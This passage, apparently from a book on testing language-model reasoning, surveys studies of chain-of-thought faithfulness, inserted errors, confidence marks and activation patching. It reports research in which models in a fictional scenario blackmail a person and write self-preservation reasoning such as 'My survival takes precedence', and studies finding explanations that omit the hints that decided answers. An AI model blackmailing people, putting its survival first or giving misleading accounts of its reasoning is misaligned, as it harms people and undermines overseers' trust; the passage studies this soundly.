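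Later experiments show that this depends on the task. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) started with questions that Gemma-2-9B had answered correctly. They put a mistake into one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step and had the model continue.

| Questions | Accuracy before any edit | Wrong answers after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Grade-school math (GSM8K) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
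| General knowledge (MMLU) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Difficult reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The type of mistake explains little of this pattern. Changing a number led to a wrong answer 64.5% of the time on a hard arithmetic task, far more often than in grade-school math. A small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, followed the inserted mistakes less often.

Part of the gradient may arise because models are more likely to answer hard questions incorrectly, with or without an edit. Words from the inserted mistakes reappeared more often in continuations that ended in wrong answers, which suggests that the mistakes mattered. Restarting the unedited reasoning from the same point would measure how much they mattered. A correct answer after an edit is also ambiguous, because the model may have ignored its written reasoning or may have read it and corrected the mistake. Jia and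 Mu tried to distinguish these cases by using a model as a judge, but the share of recoveries it classified as ignoring the mistake ranged from 4% to 89%, depending on its instructions.

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut off the reasoning of three models after each sentence and made them answer immediately. Confidence in the final answer usually jumped at a single sentence, on average around the middle of the reasoning. The jump came after 13% to 23% of the text for Gemma 4 and after 43% to 68% for gpt-oss-20b. The researchers conclude that the text after the jump has little or no influence on the answer.

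They checked this by altering numbers in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to competition math problems. When they altered 20% of the numbers before the jump, the model kept its answer 61% of the time, compared with 95% when they altered numbers after it. But the comparison is uneven, because the second version still contained all the correct early reasoning, while the first contained nothing after the jump that could correct the errors. When they altered half of the later numbers, the model kept its answer only 72% of the time, so the later text does have some effect. Later steps may also serve as checks. If a check had overturned the answer, the jump would probably have come at that point, so the method is bound to find few decisive checks after the jump.

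Handwritten edits to a model's reasoning can understate how much that reasoning affects its answer. Macar and colleagues used a fictional scenario in which models sometimes blackmail a person, and inserted sentences expressing doubts or ethical concerns into the reasoning. Sentences written by people or taken from other chains of thought had little effect on the rate of blackmail. They then had the model generate many candidates for the next sentence and kept those with the desired meaning. These had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated the blackmail. A model can more easily ignore a sentence that doesn't fit the preceding text, so a null result from a handwritten edit is weak evidence that the reasoning doesn't matter.

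Removing the reasoning entirely is also difficult. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) told 29 open models to show no working, but the models still answered at length a third of the time. For the most accurate of the study's 36 models, step-by-step reasoning added 2.7 points over the answers it gave when asked to show no working, and 16.0 points over the answers it had to give immediately. Developers of leading models no longer let users turn reasoning off, so a tester has to specify how the "no reasoning" condition works.

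### Inserting confidence marks

An edit can also change how confident a model appears to be in its own work. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens*, had four open models solve math problems step by step. After each step, the models stated the probability that the step was correct and the probability that everything so far was correct. Claude Opus 5.5 then found the first error in each of the 2,017 faulty solutions.

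The models' confidence rarely fell much when they made these errors. At the first wrong step, their average confidence that everything so far was correct was between 95.1% and 99.9%. When steps at the same position in a solution were compared, confidence distinguished wrong steps from correct ones with an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.56, where 0.5 is chance. Llama's confidence fell by 10 points or more at 8.7% of the errors, and the other models' confidence fell that much at fewer than 2%.

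Theron next cut the solutions off after the wrong step, replaced both confidence marks with 95% or 10%, and had the models continue. In another version, he left the marks unchanged and added a sentence to indicate that the step probably contained an error. He also inserted the 95% and 10% marks after correct steps. The models wrote 27,568 continuations in total. The table shows how often they reached the correct answer when the prompt had no special instructions about low confidence.

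| Model | Wrong step, marked 95% | Wrong step, marked 10% | Wrong step, with a warning | Correct step, marked 95% | Correct step, marked 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% | 27.5% | 37.0% | 92.6% | 89.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6% | 20.8% | 35.2% | 81.8% | 68.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 4.7% | 8.4% | 13.3% | 69.7% | 62.1% |
| Phi-4 | 2.0% | 24.5% | 43.0% | 93.8% | 75.7% |

The 95% mark is a good control because it has the same format as the 10% mark, so any difference comes from the number. Low marks helped all four models recover from errors but also made them abandon correct work. With an instruction to reexamine earlier steps whenever confidence fell below 50%, the low mark lowered Llama's score on correct steps by 22.8 points.

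These losses matter to anyone who wants a separate program to flag suspicious steps. Without the extra instruction, a low mark raises Llama's score by 10.2 points when the step is wrong and lowers it by 13.0 points when the step is right. Flagging therefore helps only if more than 56% of the flagged steps are wrong (13.0/(10.2 + 13.0)).

Theron concludes that the main obstacle to self-correction is detecting errors, not repairing them. The experiment supports the claim about detection better than the claim about repair. Even when warned about the exact step, no model reached the correct answer more than 43% of the time, so repair is also a serious obstacle. The study covers only small models without special training in extended reasoning, and the Phi-4 results come from only 25 problems. It also measured only stated confidence, so the models may have registered some errors internally.

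### Intervening on internal activations

A language model produces each word by passing long lists of numbers, called activations, through a series of layers. In activation patching, a tester runs the model on two prompts, copies some activations from one run into the other and checks whether the answer changes. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) treats activation patching as mediation analysis in which the mediator is a component of the model rather than the written reasoning.

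*Causal Tongue-Tie* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) applied such methods to 80 CLadder questions whose stories contradict common sense, such as one in which smoking prevents lung cancer. Open models from three families answered between 35% and 52.5% of the questions correctly. Yet a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's activations as input, recovered the answer the story supported at least 96.9% of the time.

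A probe shows that information is present, not that the model uses it, so the researchers also changed the activations of Qwen2.5-7B.

- **Removing a direction:** they found a pattern in the activations that distinguished a question about cause and effect from its reverse. Removing it erased 96% of the difference between the model's predictions for the two, while removing a random pattern of the same size had almost no effect.
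- **Strengthening the direction:** this barely changed the answers.
- **Replacing the whole state:** they took 42 questions the model had answered wrongly and replaced the activations at the last word of the prompt with those from a similar question that agreed with common sense. The model then got 57% right.

The 57% in the last result is not clearly better than chance, because random yes/no answers would get half of the 42 questions right and the 95% interval runs from 42% to 71%. The replacement did work much better than inserting activations from an unrelated source, but the researchers made it at the last of the model's 28 layers, where the activations may already contain the other question's finished answer.

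Still, the experiments give evidence about why a model answers wrongly, which accuracy scores don't. The model may never have worked out the right answer, or it may have worked it out and failed to express it, and these results point toward the second explanation. A prompt experiment in the same study also supports this explanation. When Qwen2.5-7B chose between two labeled arrows instead of answering yes or no, the share of answers that matched the story rose from 26% to 99%. Ding and Zhang acknowledge that the format of the questions partly explains the probe's success.

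Patching can also test whether a model uses its written reasoning. *Bypassing the Rationale* (2026) describes replacing the activations at the reasoning text and comparing the damage with the damage from similar replacements elsewhere. In some cases the reasoning looked plausible but had almost no influence on the answer. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) reports that patching in activations associated with a user's suggestion changed the wording of the reasoning and sometimes the answer.

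Predicting a model's behavior from its activations is easier than controlling that behavior by changing them. Jia and Mu could predict from Gemma's activations whether it would follow an inserted mistake, but pushing the activations along a single direction never reliably changed what it did. Pushing along eight directions changed its behavior in about a quarter of the cases where it had followed the mistake.

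Changing the activations, like editing a prompt, can also do more than intended. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that patching may create internal states that never occur naturally, or change several related variables at once. If two parts of the network do the same job, disabling one may have no visible effect, which is the problem of overdetermination again. The book recommends combining several kinds of intervention and repeating them on new prompts.

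### Which prompts the result covers

The interval of 0.09 to 0.21 for the Tuesday cue covers only the uncertainty from sampling 200 questions of one kind. The cue's effect could be different for questions about surgery, longer prompts or another version of the model. The average of 0.15 could also combine an effect of 0.30 for mild patients with no effect for severe ones.

An intervention's effect can differ greatly between groups of prompts. In Jia and Mu's experiment, an inserted mistake led Gemma to a wrong answer on 7.5% of attempts in high-school psychology and 53.7% in global facts, even though all the questions had the same format. A tester should sample prompts from the intended use, report results by subgroup, and repeat the experiment when the model changes.

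### Explanations that leave out the cause

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) calls an explanation faithful if it reflects the information the model relied on to reach its answer. The usual test is to add a hint that changes the answer and see whether the reasoning mentions the hint. Jia and Mu cite a 2025 study in which reasoning models acknowledged relying on a hint less than 20% of the time. In Zaman and Srivastava's tests of three small models, at least 80% of the explanations did not mention the hint that had changed the answer.

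Zaman and Srivastava object that leaving something out makes an explanation incomplete, not false. When Gemma-3-4B answered the same question 16 times, the chance that at least one explanation mentioned the professor was close to 90%. More attempts hardly helped when the hint was in a metadata tag or a pattern of black squares. The distinction is reasonable, but a doctor at the clinic will normally read only one explanation. If it leaves out the factor that decided the answer, the doctor won't know to question that factor.

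A stated reason can also have little effect on a model's decision. In the blackmail scenario, four reasoning models sometimes wrote sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations." Macar and colleagues removed these sentences and regenerated the text until the idea no longer appeared. The models' decisions hardly changed, while removing sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect. This doesn't rule out self-preservation as a motive, because whatever led a model to write such a sentence could still affect its decision after the sentence is gone.

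A model's explanation can be faithful and still describe bad reasoning. If a model advises against the clinic's treatment because treated patients recover less often, that may be an accurate account of what it relied on. A tester can check by changing the mix of mild and severe patients the doctors treat, so that the overall recovery rates change but the rates for mild and severe patients stay the same. If the advice changes, the model was relying on the overall rates, which are the wrong comparison.
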